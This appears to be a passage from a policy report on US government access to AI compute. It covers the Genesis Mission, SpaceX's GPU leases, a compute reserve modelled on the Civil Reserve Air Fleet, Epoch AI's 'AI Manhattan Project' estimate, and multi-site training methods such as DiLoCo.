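The dispute matters for pooling because the mission needs scientists as much as chips. Scientists supply the data and the problems, and they are less likely to help build a shared platform if they think it is taking the money that pays their students.

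### Whether anyone is training a frontier model

None of the projects the department has described trains a general-purpose model at frontier scale. The executive order calls for scientific foundation models, which learn from data in a particular field, and for AI agents that can test hypotheses. A scientific foundation model might predict how a new alloy behaves under radiation but be unable to do general tasks such as writing a letter.

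The twelve Phase II projects from October fit that description. They cover fusion, the structure of RNA, particle physics, geothermal energy, rare-earth extraction, enzymes, rugged microchips, quantum error correction, magnets and the operation of particle accelerators, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*. The most general project, at Argonne, uses AI to write and check scientific software. The average budget is about $13 million over three years. OpenAI spent roughly $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs for its released models, if Denain and Wu's estimate is right. The teams also get supercomputer time, so their budgets understate their resources, but the gap is very wide.

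Two other parts of the program come closer. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reported that the December 2025 awards included $30 million for Argonne to lead a consortium on "transformational" AI models for science. In August 2026 the department invited applications for a Genesis Open Models Initiative. If the mission ever produces a general model, it may well start there.

The hardware could eventually support a frontier training run. When Nvidia announced Solstice in 2025, it said scientists would use the machine to train frontier models for open science. If each Blackwell chip counts as three H100s and training achieves about a third of a chip's peak speed, Solstice could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about two months. AI companies will probably be training much larger models by the time Solstice opens, but a run of that size would still be far larger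 than anything in the current Genesis portfolio.

But the run would need the whole machine, including any part the vendors keep for themselves. Gil has promised to spread compute across the entire scientific community, and a two-month run would force everyone else who uses Solstice to wait. The department would also face the hiring problem Lockwood described.

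## Agreements that reserve computing capacity in advance

The credits that companies pledged to the Genesis Mission will pay for compute, but unlike a capacity reservation, they don't set aside any chips. AI companies already reserve chips from each other on a large scale, while Oak Ridge's lease of Lux is one of the few public examples of the US government reserving capacity.

### What a reservation contract has to settle

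In June 2026 Google agreed to rent about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, with supporting processors and memory, from SpaceX. SpaceX disclosed the main terms in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026) analyzed each side's obligations under those terms.

Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, or about $30.4 billion. SpaceX had until September 30 to get the chips running and charged a lower fee while it added them. If SpaceX was more than a month late, Google could end the agreement, or keep the chips that had arrived and pay proportionately less. With only 80,000 chips ready, the monthly fee would fall to about $670 million. The fee is flat, so Google seems to pay the same however much it uses the chips.

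After December 31, 2026, either company can end the contract on 90 days' notice, so Google is guaranteed the chips, and SpaceX the money, only until about the end of March 2027. Those six months cover about $5.5 billion in payments and 660,000 of a possible 3.6 million GPU-months.

The published terms don't specify the exact type of chip or who gets priority when capacity runs short, and a government would need to know both. A customer who reserves "10,000 GPUs" without naming a model could end up with old ones. If a power failure shut down half of a shared data center, a refund might satisfy a company that runs a chatbot, but it would be little use to a military command during a war.

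### How firm the SpaceX leases are

News reports have valued Anthropic's lease from SpaceX at about $45 billion, $84.5 billion and $120.5 billion, mainly because the two companies kept changing the deal. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the first figure, which comes from SpaceX's filing in May, when the price was $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reports that Reuters took the $84.5 billion figure from a confidential draft of Anthropic's share prospectus in September. Anthropic itself published the $120.5 billion figure on October 26 as the most it could spend.

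*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings. In June SpaceX described a lease of about 325,000 GPUs. Either side could give 90 days' notice after the first three months, so the lease could have ended in early November. In October Anthropic described two agreements that will cost about $3.1 billion a month in total once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. Neither side can give the required 90 days' notice before January 2027 for one agreement and March for the other, so the earliest they could end is between April and June. If both ran until the end of June at the full rate, Anthropic would owe about $22 billion from December onwards. These terms supersede the figure of $15 billion a year that Epoch AI reported.

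| Customer | Chips, as disclosed | Full monthly fee | Earliest possible end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June terms | About 325,000 Nvidia GPUs | $1.25 billion | Early November 2026 |
| Anthropic, October terms | Nvidia GPUs, number not given | About $3.1 billion, expected from December 2026 | April to June 2027 |
| Google | About 110,000 Nvidia GPUs | $920 million from October 2026 | End of March 2027 |
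| Reflection AI | Nvidia GB300, number not given | $150 million from July 2026 | About the end of 2026 |
| Unnamed customer, September 2026 | Not given | $1.11 billion from December 2026 | Not given |

The startup Reflection, which also signed one of the Pentagon's classified agreements in May, is renting Blackwell-generation chips in Colossus 2 to train its open models, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX*. The lease runs through 2029, but either company can end it on 90 days' notice after the first three months. SpaceX has not named the customer in its September deal.

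SpaceX's accounts also suggest that customers have firmly committed to only a small part of the full value of their leases. The company reported $14.1 billion in new cloud agreements for the second quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026), while its leases with Anthropic, Google and Reflection were then worth more than $80 billion over their full terms. Six months of each lease at full price comes to about $13.9 billion, so SpaceX may have counted only the months that customers could not cancel.

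SpaceX prefers short commitments so that it can take the chips back. Musk wrote in May that the short term "was our request, not Anthropic's", and that if compute became very tight SpaceX "might need it back". Its chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, said in September that most of the company's hosting agreements have commitments of about six months, according to Asianet Newsable. He didn't want SpaceX to hold back its own products, such as Grok, by giving away compute "forever". The company also told the SEC that it could easily find other customers for Anthropic's capacity because frontier AI compute was scarce.

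The right to leave helps the customers too. In *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Sridhar Tayur, a professor of operations management at Carnegie Mellon University, warned that they could leave if cheaper compute became available. Google told the New York Times that it wanted the chips as short-term "bridge capacity" for its Gemini Enterprise service, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX signs $920 million per month deal with Google*. In November an unconfirmed account of an Anthropic meeting with analysts suggested that its lease would not last beyond mid-2027. Musk answered that SpaceX was willing to take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite, Infobae reported. Neither Google nor Anthropic is known to have given notice.

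Anthropic has much firmer contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Most can be cancelled only if one side commits a serious breach and fails to correct it, and Anthropic must pay even for capacity it doesn't use. This is expensive if demand falls, but a customer that can't do without the chips may prefer such a contract if it binds the supplier equally.

A long contract can't supply chips from an unfinished data center. Anthropic disclosed $213.8 billion of commitments that depend on another company's financing, facilities or approvals, or that carry termination rights, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). It expects only $4.3 billion of that by the end of September 2027. By November its total commitments, almost all for compute and infrastructure, had reached about $900.9 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. If a government waits until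 a crisis to look for reserved chips, private customers will have booked much of the supply years earlier.

### What the government has signed and what it has only discussed

On July 17, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that SpaceX was in talks to provide the Pentagon with data center capacity for AI, possibly worth billions of dollars. According to eWeek's *SpaceX Could Challenge AWS, Microsoft and Google in Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), the Pentagon would use the capacity to train and run models, and SpaceX had discussed charging less than its competitors. The two sides had not finalized anything.

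By the end of November, there was no public sign that SpaceX and the Pentagon had signed a contract. In mid-September, *SpaceX добавила себе ещё $13,3 млрд в год на дата-центрах* (2026) counted four compute contracts that SpaceX had signed that year and mentioned only reported talks with the Pentagon. On November 30, Daily Pakistan described the company's compute business in some detail without mentioning a Pentagon lease. The Pentagon doesn't announce all its contracts, so this isn't conclusive, but the arrangement remains a reported negotiation.

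If SpaceX offered the Pentagon its usual terms, SpaceX could take the chips back on 90 days' notice after the first few months. It would be most likely to do this when compute was scarce, which is when the Pentagon would most need the chips. The Pentagon would want a longer fixed period, or a clause that let only the customer end the contract early. SpaceX would probably charge more for either, since it would be giving up the flexibility that Johnsen described. It would also have to get its buildings approved for classified data before the Pentagon could use them for its most sensitive work.

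The Defense Department already buys cloud services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle through a contract program called the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability. The four companies' contracts share a $9 billion ceiling. Military offices order services as they need them, so the ceiling does not itself reserve any AI chips.

The department has also requested $30 billion for an "Artificial Intelligence Arsenal" to secure advanced chips and expand its computing resources. Congress had not approved the money when eWeek reported on the request in July. The sum is close to what Google would pay SpaceX for 110,000 GPUs over 33 months, so it could fund a large reservation if most of it were spent on compute.

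In November 2025, Amazon said it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing capacity for US government customers, with construction starting in 2026. The plan would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts, more than the roughly 1 gigawatt that Colossus and Colossus II provided together in early 2026. The new capacity would go into the parts of Amazon's cloud built for government work, including its Secret and Top Secret regions.

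Amazon's announcement described its own investment plan and did not commit any agency to buy the capacity. The words "up to" also leave Amazon free to spend less if agencies don't order enough. Still, the plan could give the government a kind of priority that SpaceX's leases lack. An ordinary business can't rent machines in a Top Secret region, so a chatbot company could not outbid the Pentagon for them. Federal agencies would compete mainly with each other, unless they reserved particular machines in advance.

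### Leasing chips or holding an option on them

All of SpaceX's known contracts are leases of machines that the customer uses from the start. No published agreement appears to give the US government an option on a large number of AI chips.

An option could cost much less than a lease. Suppose the government wants 20,000 GPUs for emergencies. At the price per chip that Google pays SpaceX, leasing them would cost about $2 billion a year, and most of them might sit idle. Under an option, the provider could rent the same chips to customers who agree to give them up at short notice. If those customers demanded a 20% discount, the government would have to pay the provider about $400 million a year to cover the difference. It would pay the full price only while it was using the chips.

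Cloud companies already sell compute on interruptible terms. Amazon's "Spot" service rents out spare machines at a discount and can take them back with two minutes' warning. This suits jobs that save their progress regularly and can resume later, such as many research experiments, but not a hospital's booking system. An option would therefore work best on chips that run research and training.

The main drawback of an option is that the government would first use the machines during an emergency. A lease gives staff months to install models, move data and fix faults, but the holder of an option has to arrange all that in advance or lose much of the notice period to it.

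### How the Civil Reserve Air Fleet works

The US military has a similar problem with aircraft. It needs far more transport planes in a war than in peacetime, and if it bought enough for a war, many would sit unused for years. Since the early 1950s it has relied on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, a voluntary program in which US airlines pledge aircraft by contract. In return, the airlines can compete for the military's peacetime passenger and cargo business.

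The Defense Department accepts an airline only after checking that it is safe and that its aircraft are suitable, and the airline must keep at least four full crews for each plane. The department can call up aircraft in three stages: for a regional crisis, for a major war and for national mobilization. Once the military assigns a mission, the airline has one to three days to provide the plane, depending on the stage. The airline's own crews fly and maintain it, and the military decides where it goes.

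The department used the program in the Gulf War, from August 1990 into 1991, when commercial airlines carried more than 60% of the troops who travelled by air and about a quarter of the air cargo. It called up aircraft again for the Iraq war in 2003. In August 2021 it activated 18 planes from six airlines to help with the evacuation from Afghanistan. They carried people onward from safer airports, which freed military aircraft for the dangerous flights into and out of Kabul.

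Airlines had reason to worry that a competitor with fewer pledged aircraft could take over their routes while their planes were away. After the Gulf War, the government strengthened the incentive to join by tying more of its ordinary travel business to membership.

Agreements that reserve computing capacity in advance give the government more authority than a normal customer has, although the companies stay separate and keep their property. The agreements also set the terms before an emergency, so officials don't have to negotiate during one. The government can issue priority orders under the Defense Production Act without an advance pledge, but those orders don't ensure that the provider has tested equipment and approved staff ready.

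### What a compute version would need

Companies would need to pledge particular chips to a compute reserve, because a pledge in dollars would not fix the number of chips. The contract would also have to specify how many must be in one place with fast links between them. Musk said in November that rental prices were rising for large connected clusters but falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs, according to Daily Pakistan. A company would therefore save money by pledging twenty blocks of 1,000 chips rather than the single cluster of 20,000 that a large training run would need.

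A reserve of 20,000 Blackwell chips, a fifth as many as Solstice will have, would take about ten months to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's, which is too slow for most emergencies. It could still run many copies of an existing model, for example to search for weaknesses in the software that controls power grids.

The provider must also be free to hand over the chips it pledges. SpaceX has leased hundreds of thousands of GPUs to Anthropic and Google, and it couldn't give those chips to the government at short notice without breaking the leases. It would have to pledge chips it keeps for Grok, or persuade those customers to accept interruptions in return for a lower price. The pledge would also need updating every year or two, because a chip loses value as a reserve much faster than a cargo plane does.

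Security approval is harder for a data center than for most flights. Before the military can put secret data on a machine, it has to approve the building, the network and the maintenance staff, which can take months, so the provider would have to get approval in peacetime. After the emergency, the provider would want to return the machines to commercial use and might have to destroy storage drives that had held secret files. A cheaper design would keep a small part of the reserve approved for classified work at all times and use the rest for unclassified jobs, such as designing vaccines or forecasting hurricane paths.

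Regular tests would show whether the pledged chips were available. Once a year, the government could take over a 20,000-chip cluster for a weekend, install a model, run a set of test problems and hand the machines back. At the price Google pays SpaceX, 48 hours would cost about $11 million. A drill would reveal missing passwords and slow data links while the consequences were still small. It would also let the company's engineers practice stopping their own jobs safely.

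The airline comparison is weakest on payment. Government travel appeals to airlines partly because it fills seats that might otherwise be empty, whereas SpaceX says it can easily rent out any chips a customer gives up. The government's peacetime AI business is also small beside private demand. The four prototype agreements with the laboratories started at about $2 million each, while SpaceX's deals had commitments worth $41.1 billion a year by September, even at the earlier price for Anthropic. A promise of ordinary federal work probably wouldn't persuade a company to pledge a large cluster. The government would have to pay a standby fee, like the $400 million a year in the example above, and Congress would have to renew it in years when nobody used the reserve. If the AI boom slowed and providers had empty data centers, federal business would be a much better incentive.

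The notice period has to match the emergency, and the 90 days in SpaceX's leases would be far too long in a fast-moving crisis. A training job that saves its progress can stop within hours, so a provider could free its own research chips in about a day, as airlines do with planes in the first stage of their program. Customers who use the chips to serve the public would need longer to move elsewhere. A compute reserve could copy the airline program's stages, calling on research chips first and customers' chips only in a wider crisis. The contract would have to specify who can declare each stage and how long the government may keep the chips.

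A long call-up would hurt a laboratory that competes closely with others. If the government took a third of one company's research chips for three months, competitors could use the time to release a better model. Airlines also risked losing business to competitors on their routes, but an airline can win back passengers more easily than a laboratory can catch up on lost research. The reserve could reduce this risk by asking every member to pledge the same share of its chips and calling on all of them at once. Members would also need a promise that the government wouldn't use their chips to train a model for a rival.

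## How much compute these arrangements add up to

The Defense Department's contracts are capped in dollars, the Genesis commitments are mostly credits, and the national laboratories' machines are measured in chips. Comparing them in GPU-months requires a monthly price per GPU. SpaceX's leases provide two such prices, because its filings list both the monthly fee and the number of GPUs.

### The price of one GPU for a month

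Under the first terms SpaceX disclosed, Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs, or about $3,850 each. Google's $920 million for about 110,000 GPUs is about $8,360 each, more than twice as much.

Most of the gap probably comes from the age of the chips. IT之家's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁* (2026) reported that SpaceX was offering new customers H200s, an older Nvidia chip that Anthropic now rents, for about $5 an hour, or $3,650 a month. Newer Blackwell chips were $10 to $12 an hour, or $7,300 to $8,760 a month. Anthropic's original fee therefore looks like the price of mostly older chips, and Google's like that of Blackwells. If each Blackwell does the work of three H100s, Google pays about $2,800 a month per H100-equivalent.

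Prices for short rentals change quickly. On one exchange, a Blackwell B200 cost $6.11 an hour on May 30, 2026 and $4.22 on June 21, according to *Alarmzeichen für NVIDIA-Aktie?* (2026). The June price comes to about $3,080 a month, less than half of what SpaceX was asking for Blackwells in November. SpaceX's offers were also spot prices for small clusters, according to CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026). The two big leases are a better guide for a government that wants a large block of chips, so the sums below use them.

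### The arrangements in GPU-months

A single $200 million ceiling, if spent entirely on compute, would buy 52,000 GPU-months at Anthropic's original price, or about 4,300 chips for a year. At Google's price, it would buy about 2,000 chips for a year.

| Money | GPU-months at $3,850 | GPU-months at $8,360 |
|---|---|---|
| First obligations under the four Defense Department contracts, $8 million | 2,100 | 960 |
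| One Defense Department ceiling, $200 million | 52,000 | 24,000 |
| All four ceilings, $800 million | 208,000 | 96,000 |
| Genesis commitments, $2.4 billion | 624,000 | 287,000 |

The four ceilings combined would pay for about 19 days of Anthropic's original lease, or 26 days of Google's. The Genesis commitments would cover Anthropic's lease for about two months and Google's for two and a half. The $8 million that the Defense Department first committed would have paid for less than five hours of Anthropic's original lease.

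The October terms don't specify a number of chips, but $3.1 billion a month would pay for between 370,000 GPUs at Google's price and 800,000 at the original price. The four contract ceilings combined would cover eight days of that fee, and the Genesis money would cover a little over three weeks.

The next table converts everything to H100-equivalents so that these sums can be compared with real machines. The ranges for the two sums of money come from counting each chip in Anthropic's original lease as one H100, which is slightly too low, and each of Google's as three. The entry for Grok 4 assumes chips train at about a third of their peak speed.

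| Compute | H100-equivalent GPU-months |
|---|---|
| Four Defense Department ceilings | 0.2 to 0.3 million |
| Genesis commitments | 0.6 to 0.9 million |
| Equinox at Argonne, for a year | 0.4 million |
| Solstice at Argonne, for a year | 3.6 million |
| One training run the size of Grok 4's | 0.6 million |
| Colossus 1, for a year | 3.6 million |
| OpenAI at its end-2025 level, for a year | 20 million |
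| Five biggest frontier laboratories at their end-2025 level, for a year | 73 million |

Solstice would provide more compute in one year than all the Defense Department ceilings and Genesis commitments combined, even if its vendors kept half of the machine. Renting 100,000 GPUs at Google's price would cost about $10 billion a year, compared with the $2.4 billion in credits announced for the Genesis Mission.

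The Genesis commitments would just about cover one final training run the size of Grok 4's, which xAI finished in 2025, but not the experiments that come before it, which usually cost far more. They would probably cover a smaller share of a newer frontier run. SpaceX was already training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 in May 2026, according to its share prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026). Developers often don't publish the size of their runs, and Epoch AI has had to infer some of them from benchmark scores.

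SpaceX told investors to expect $35 billion to $40 billion of capital spending in the last quarter of 2026, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *SpaceX (Q3 Results)* (2026). At that rate, it would spend the equivalent of the Genesis commitments about every six days, though some of the money goes to rockets and satellites. Its installed compute reached 1.7 gigawatts on September 30, according to *Первый коммерческий старт Starship, 113 запусков ракет, 11 100 спутников* (2026). Colossus 1 has more than 220,000 GPUs and uses more than 300 megawatts, according to IBTimes UK. At the same ratio, 1.7 gigawatts would run about 1.2 million GPUs. The real number is probably lower because newer chips draw more power, but it would still be many times Solstice's 100,000.

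### What the totals leave out

The first table assumes that every dollar buys compute at rental prices, which greatly overstates the compute behind credits for using a company's model. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). If the company's $150 million Genesis pledge is Claude usage at normal prices, delivering it might take only about $22 million of computing. The credits would still be worth their full value to a scientist who needs answers from Claude, but they wouldn't provide chips to train a fusion model.

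Anthropic's 40% discount for federal agencies works in the government's favour, because each dollar buys two-thirds more usage.

Buying chips could also be much cheaper than renting them. SpaceX's finance chief said that new data centers were paying for themselves in less than a year, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, NVDA Jump Overnight*. Hargreaves Lansdown puts the cost of building a gigawatt at $30 billion to $50 billion. If the Genesis commitments were cash, they could pay for 50 to 80 megawatts, or between a sixth and a quarter of Colossus 1, which the government could use for several years. But building would take time, and the government would have to find a site, power and staff.

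Classified spending is missing too, and nobody outside the government can say how large it is. It probably doesn't include another system the size of Solstice, because a hundred thousand Blackwell chips need about 140 megawatts before cooling, and both a power company and Nvidia would know about them. Several thousand chips at an existing secure site would be much easier to keep secret and would be enough to run models for analysts.

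New appropriations could change the totals most. The Defense Department requested $30 billion for its "Artificial Intelligence Arsenal", enough to rent about 300,000 GPUs for a year at Google's price, or 650,000 at Anthropic's original price. The request is 12 times the Genesis commitments, but it would cover less than ten months of Anthropic's lease at the full October rate, and some of the money would go to things other than rent.

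### What it would cost to match one laboratory

Anthropic is the easiest leading laboratory to compare against because its share offering made its accounts public. It spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic may spend $750 billion on computing costs as IPO plans advance* (2026), and $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. It spent $5.6 billion of that in the second quarter, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026), which cites Fortune. A government would need about $18 billion a year to match the company's half-year rate, or about $22 billion to match its second-quarter rate. Even the lower figure is more than twice what the Energy Department's Office of Science received in 2026.

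If the government wanted compute only for research and training, it could leave out the cost of serving Claude's customers. Training, research and internal use made up at least 66% of Anthropic's computing bill, so $12 billion to $15 billion would cover them.

The same money would not buy the same number of chips, however. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that Anthropic had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Renting that many for a year would cost about $40 billion at Google's price, or $55 billion at the first Anthropic price if each chip counts as one H100. Anthropic pays much less than that because it has bought most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead on long contracts. When it runs short, it buys compute for short periods, which usually costs more per unit. A government that started buying late would pay the short-term price for nearly all its compute.

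The sums are also rising fast. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered all the capacity. The estimate is rough because it spreads most of the contracts evenly over their terms and Anthropic can still leave its SpaceX leases. But even if the actual cost is half that, a budget that matched Anthropic's in the summer of 2026 would fall far short by 2028. To keep up, Congress would have to commit to growth several years ahead, which it rarely does for research programs.

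### Epoch AI's estimate for a national project

A merged project could draw on far more than one laboratory's budget. Berg and Ho (2025) estimated in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI, that the United States could complete a training run of about 200,000 trillion trillion FLOP by the end of 2027. That is 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4 and about 400 times that used for Grok 4. They did not recommend such a project or predict that it would happen.

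Berg and Ho reached the number in two ways, one of which starts from past government spending. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American GDP at its peak, about $122 billion in today's economy, and NASA's spending during the Apollo program reached 0.8%, or about $244 billion. They assumed that the government would spend the Apollo share every year for three years, that 80% of it would go on hardware, and that each dollar would buy 30% more computing speed each year. A 100-day run using all the chips together at 40% of their top speed would then come to 120,000 trillion trillion FLOP.

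The other method starts from the supply of chips. Berg and Ho projected Nvidia's sales forward and assumed that one project would take over most of the American supply, or about 27 million H100-equivalents. They said these could deliver around 300,000 trillion trillion FLOP in 100 days. With the same settings as their first method, that many chips would produce a little under 200,000 trillion trillion, close to their headline figure.

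Both calculations assume the chips train in an 8-bit number format, in which an H100 runs twice as fast as in 16-bit. If the project had to train in 16-bit, the run would be half as large, but still about 200 times the size of Grok 4's.

Consolidation accounts for only part of the gain. Berg and Ho estimate that putting existing resources under one organisation would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five and bring progress forward by about a year. Epoch AI's later figures imply a similar multiple, with the five biggest frontier laboratories together able to use about 3.6 times as much compute as OpenAI alone at the end of 2025. *AI 2027* assumes a smaller gain, with OpenBrain's share of the world's compute increasing by a factor of 2.5.

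Without a national project, training runs would still grow, but more slowly. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* found that campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts, which companies were already discussing for 2030, could support runs of 10,000 to 300,000 trillion trillion FLOP. The project's main advantage would therefore be that it could reach in 2027 a scale that companies might reach by 2030.

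### How the assumptions held up in 2026

The spending Berg and Ho assumed looked ambitious in 2025, but private companies' plans now make it look ordinary. IT之家 puts SpaceX's expected spending on compute in 2027 at $390 billion, more than they assumed for the whole country in any one year. The plan may well slip, and SpaceX still has to raise much of the money. The government has not come close to the Apollo-sized budget. Even if companies delivered all the Genesis commitments in a single year, they would be worth about 1% of it.

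The chips also seem to be arriving faster than the estimate required. Epoch AI's figures imply that five American companies owned about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly half of the 27 million, with two years to go. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Wanted 30,000 Nvidia Racks but May Get 20,000* reports that an analyst at GF Securities expects Nvidia's suppliers to produce 96,000 cabinets of its next chip, Vera Rubin, in 2027. At 72 chips per cabinet, that is about 6.9 million chips. Even if a Rubin chip were no faster than a Blackwell, one year's production would add about 21 million H100-equivalents worldwide. Nvidia has not confirmed the forecast, and many of the chips will arrive too late to be of much use that year. Still, a project that needed 27 million H100-equivalents might no longer have to take nearly every chip in the country.

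Power is a weaker part of the estimate. Berg and Ho calculated that the project would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. They noted that power companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and they suggested using the Defense Production Act to put the project's orders first. But they seem to have assumed that the chips draw only 40% of their full power on average, and a data center must be able to supply much more than that when the chips are busy. Today's Blackwell cabinets would need at least 12.5 gigawatts to provide 27 million H100-equivalents. Rubin chips should need less, but the planned gas plants might not be enough.

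SpaceX may show how quickly a determined builder can add power. It expects to have 2.5 to 3 gigawatts of compute by the end of 2026 and about 13 gigawatts by the end of 2027. ARK Investment Management had forecast less than 8 gigawatts for the end of 2027, and Hargreaves Lansdown calls the plan to add 10 gigawatts in a year "a massive ask". If SpaceX reaches even ARK's forecast, a project using its whole fleet could then have roughly the power that Berg and Ho had in mind. The project would also have to take the chips away from Anthropic, Google and SpaceX's other customers.

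Berg and Ho left out the effect of the project's own buying on prices, and market conditions in 2026 suggest it would be large. Musk told investors in October that some H100s were renting for more than when they were new. SpaceX had tried to rent capacity elsewhere to free more of its own chips for training, but found none available. A government that tried to rent millions of chips in that market would push prices up further or have to order companies to break their contracts.

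The schedule is the part of Berg and Ho's estimate that has held up worst. It assumes three years of spending, and by late November 2026 the government had not started such a project. A project that began in 2027 could not buy and install enough new chips to finish that year, so it would have to take over machines that companies had already built. It would also need months of smaller test runs before committing every chip to one model. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more people than the company expected, and the run that Berg and Ho describe would be hundreds of times larger than Grok 4's.

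## Whether compute in separate places can work as one system

Berg and Ho assumed that all of a national project's chips would work on a single training run for 100 days. Those chips now sit on dozens of campuses in different states, and merging the companies that own or rent them would not change where they are. Until it built new sites, a merged project would have to get distant campuses to work together on one run, just as a looser pool would.

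### Why a training run needs fast links

A training run repeats one step hundreds of thousands of times or more. In the usual method, which engineers call data parallelism, each step goes like this:

1. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and takes its own share of the next batch of training text.
2. Each group works out how every weight should change for the model to predict that text better. The resulting list of changes is the gradient.
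3. The groups send each other their gradients and average them.
4. Each group applies the average to its copy, which makes all the copies identical again.

No group can begin the next step until it has the average, so one slow group or failed cable holds up all the others.

The chips inside a group exchange data far more often than separate groups do, because a large model does not fit on one chip. Most frontier models are now "mixtures of experts", which use only part of the model for each piece of text. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion at a time, according to Nvidia. The parts sit on different chips, which must exchange data at every layer of the model. In one of Nvidia's 72-chip cabinets, each chip can exchange 1.8 terabytes a second with the others, but only about a tenth of a terabyte a second with chips outside. Long-distance links can't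 match the speed inside the cabinet for thousands of chips at once, so a training run across several sites normally keeps a full copy of the model at each site and divides only the training text.

Suppose a model has one trillion parameters and each number in the gradient takes two bytes. Each site has to send about 2 terabytes at every step and receive about as much. This takes 160 seconds over a link that carries 100 gigabits a second, and 1.6 seconds over one that carries 10 terabits a second. If the chips compute for five seconds at each step and then wait for the transfer, they would be working 3% of the time on the slow link and 76% on the fast one.

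Giving each site more text to process between exchanges helps only up to a point, because beyond a certain batch size the extra text barely improves the gradient. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* estimates that a run trained on 2,000 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) would reach that point at about 1.1 billion tokens a batch. At that batch size, the run would need 1.8 million steps, so each step could take at most about five seconds if the run were to finish in 100 days.

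### Linking sites with fibre

Epoch AI used those figures to plan a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites next to existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, joined by a 4,800 km fibre network. The run would use 50,000 trillion trillion FLOP. That is about 100 times as much as Grok 4's training used and a quarter of Berg and Ho's estimate.

The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, so each site would need a link of 6 petabits a second to each of its neighbours, 30 times the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA. Each exchange would take about 0.22 seconds. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, the run would last at most five days longer than at a single site. The fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

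Only 24 milliseconds of each exchange comes from light's travel time through the fibre. Researchers at Corning, which makes optical fibre, are more concerned about this delay. Their simulation study, *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026), reports that it can significantly reduce the time GPUs spend working, even when sites are only tens to hundreds of kilometres apart. The two analyses are compatible if the Corning team had in mind shorter steps, or exchanges that need several trips back and forth. A 24-millisecond delay matters little in a five-second step but a lot in one that lasts a tenth of a second.

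Several companies already train models across buildings or sites they control. Google divided the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested a 340-billion-parameter model on two data centers 1,000 km apart. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said Microsoft had signed more than $10 billion of deals with fiber companies to connect its data centers, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Meta's Prometheus cluster in Ohio will eventually link about a million GPUs in several buildings, and Meta has already trained its Muse Wonder models on the first stage, according to Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus*.

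In July 2026 DriveNets (2026), a networking company, announced a link of 111.2 terabits a second between two GPU sites 52 miles apart. It could carry the 2 terabytes above in about 0.14 seconds. The company says the two sites work as a single cluster. One of its tests compared cabinets at one site with a pair split between the two sites, which is a much easier job than a full training run.

In all these cases one company is in charge. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) separates the number of sites in a run from the number of organisations that contribute to it. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had many sites and one coordinator, while INTELLECT-1, a small model that the startup Prime Intellect trained over the internet, had many sites and many contributing organisations. Rival laboratories that pooled their data centers would resemble INTELLECT-1, though with far more chips. The paper lists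 no real example of several parties putting their compute in one place. A national laboratory that hosted machines from two or three companies would come close to that arrangement.

Rivals would also have to lay or lease the fibre between their campuses. At Epoch AI's prices, 1,000 km of a 6-petabit link would cost about $60 million excluding switches, or roughly what Google pays SpaceX for two days of GPUs. Permits are a bigger problem because the route would probably cross several states, so a government would have to start before an emergency to have the link ready in time.

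### Exchanging updates less often

Sites can also manage with slower links if they exchange updates less often. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed the best-known way to do this at Google DeepMind. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a fixed number of steps, often 100 or more, without contacting the others. The sites then compare where they started with where they ended up:

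Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θₘ)] / M

Here θ is the weights that every site started with, and θ₁ to θₘ are the weights that the M sites ended with. Δ is the average change, which the method treats as if it were a gradient. The simplest rule sets the new weights to θ − Δ, which is the same as averaging the sites' models.

Suppose one weight starts at 1.00, and two sites end their 100 steps with 0.90 and 0.94. The average drop is 0.08, so the new shared value is 0.92. Douillard and colleagues got much better models by adding momentum, which carries over part of the change from earlier rounds. If the weight had already been falling, momentum would push it a little below 0.92. With eight sites, their method did as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

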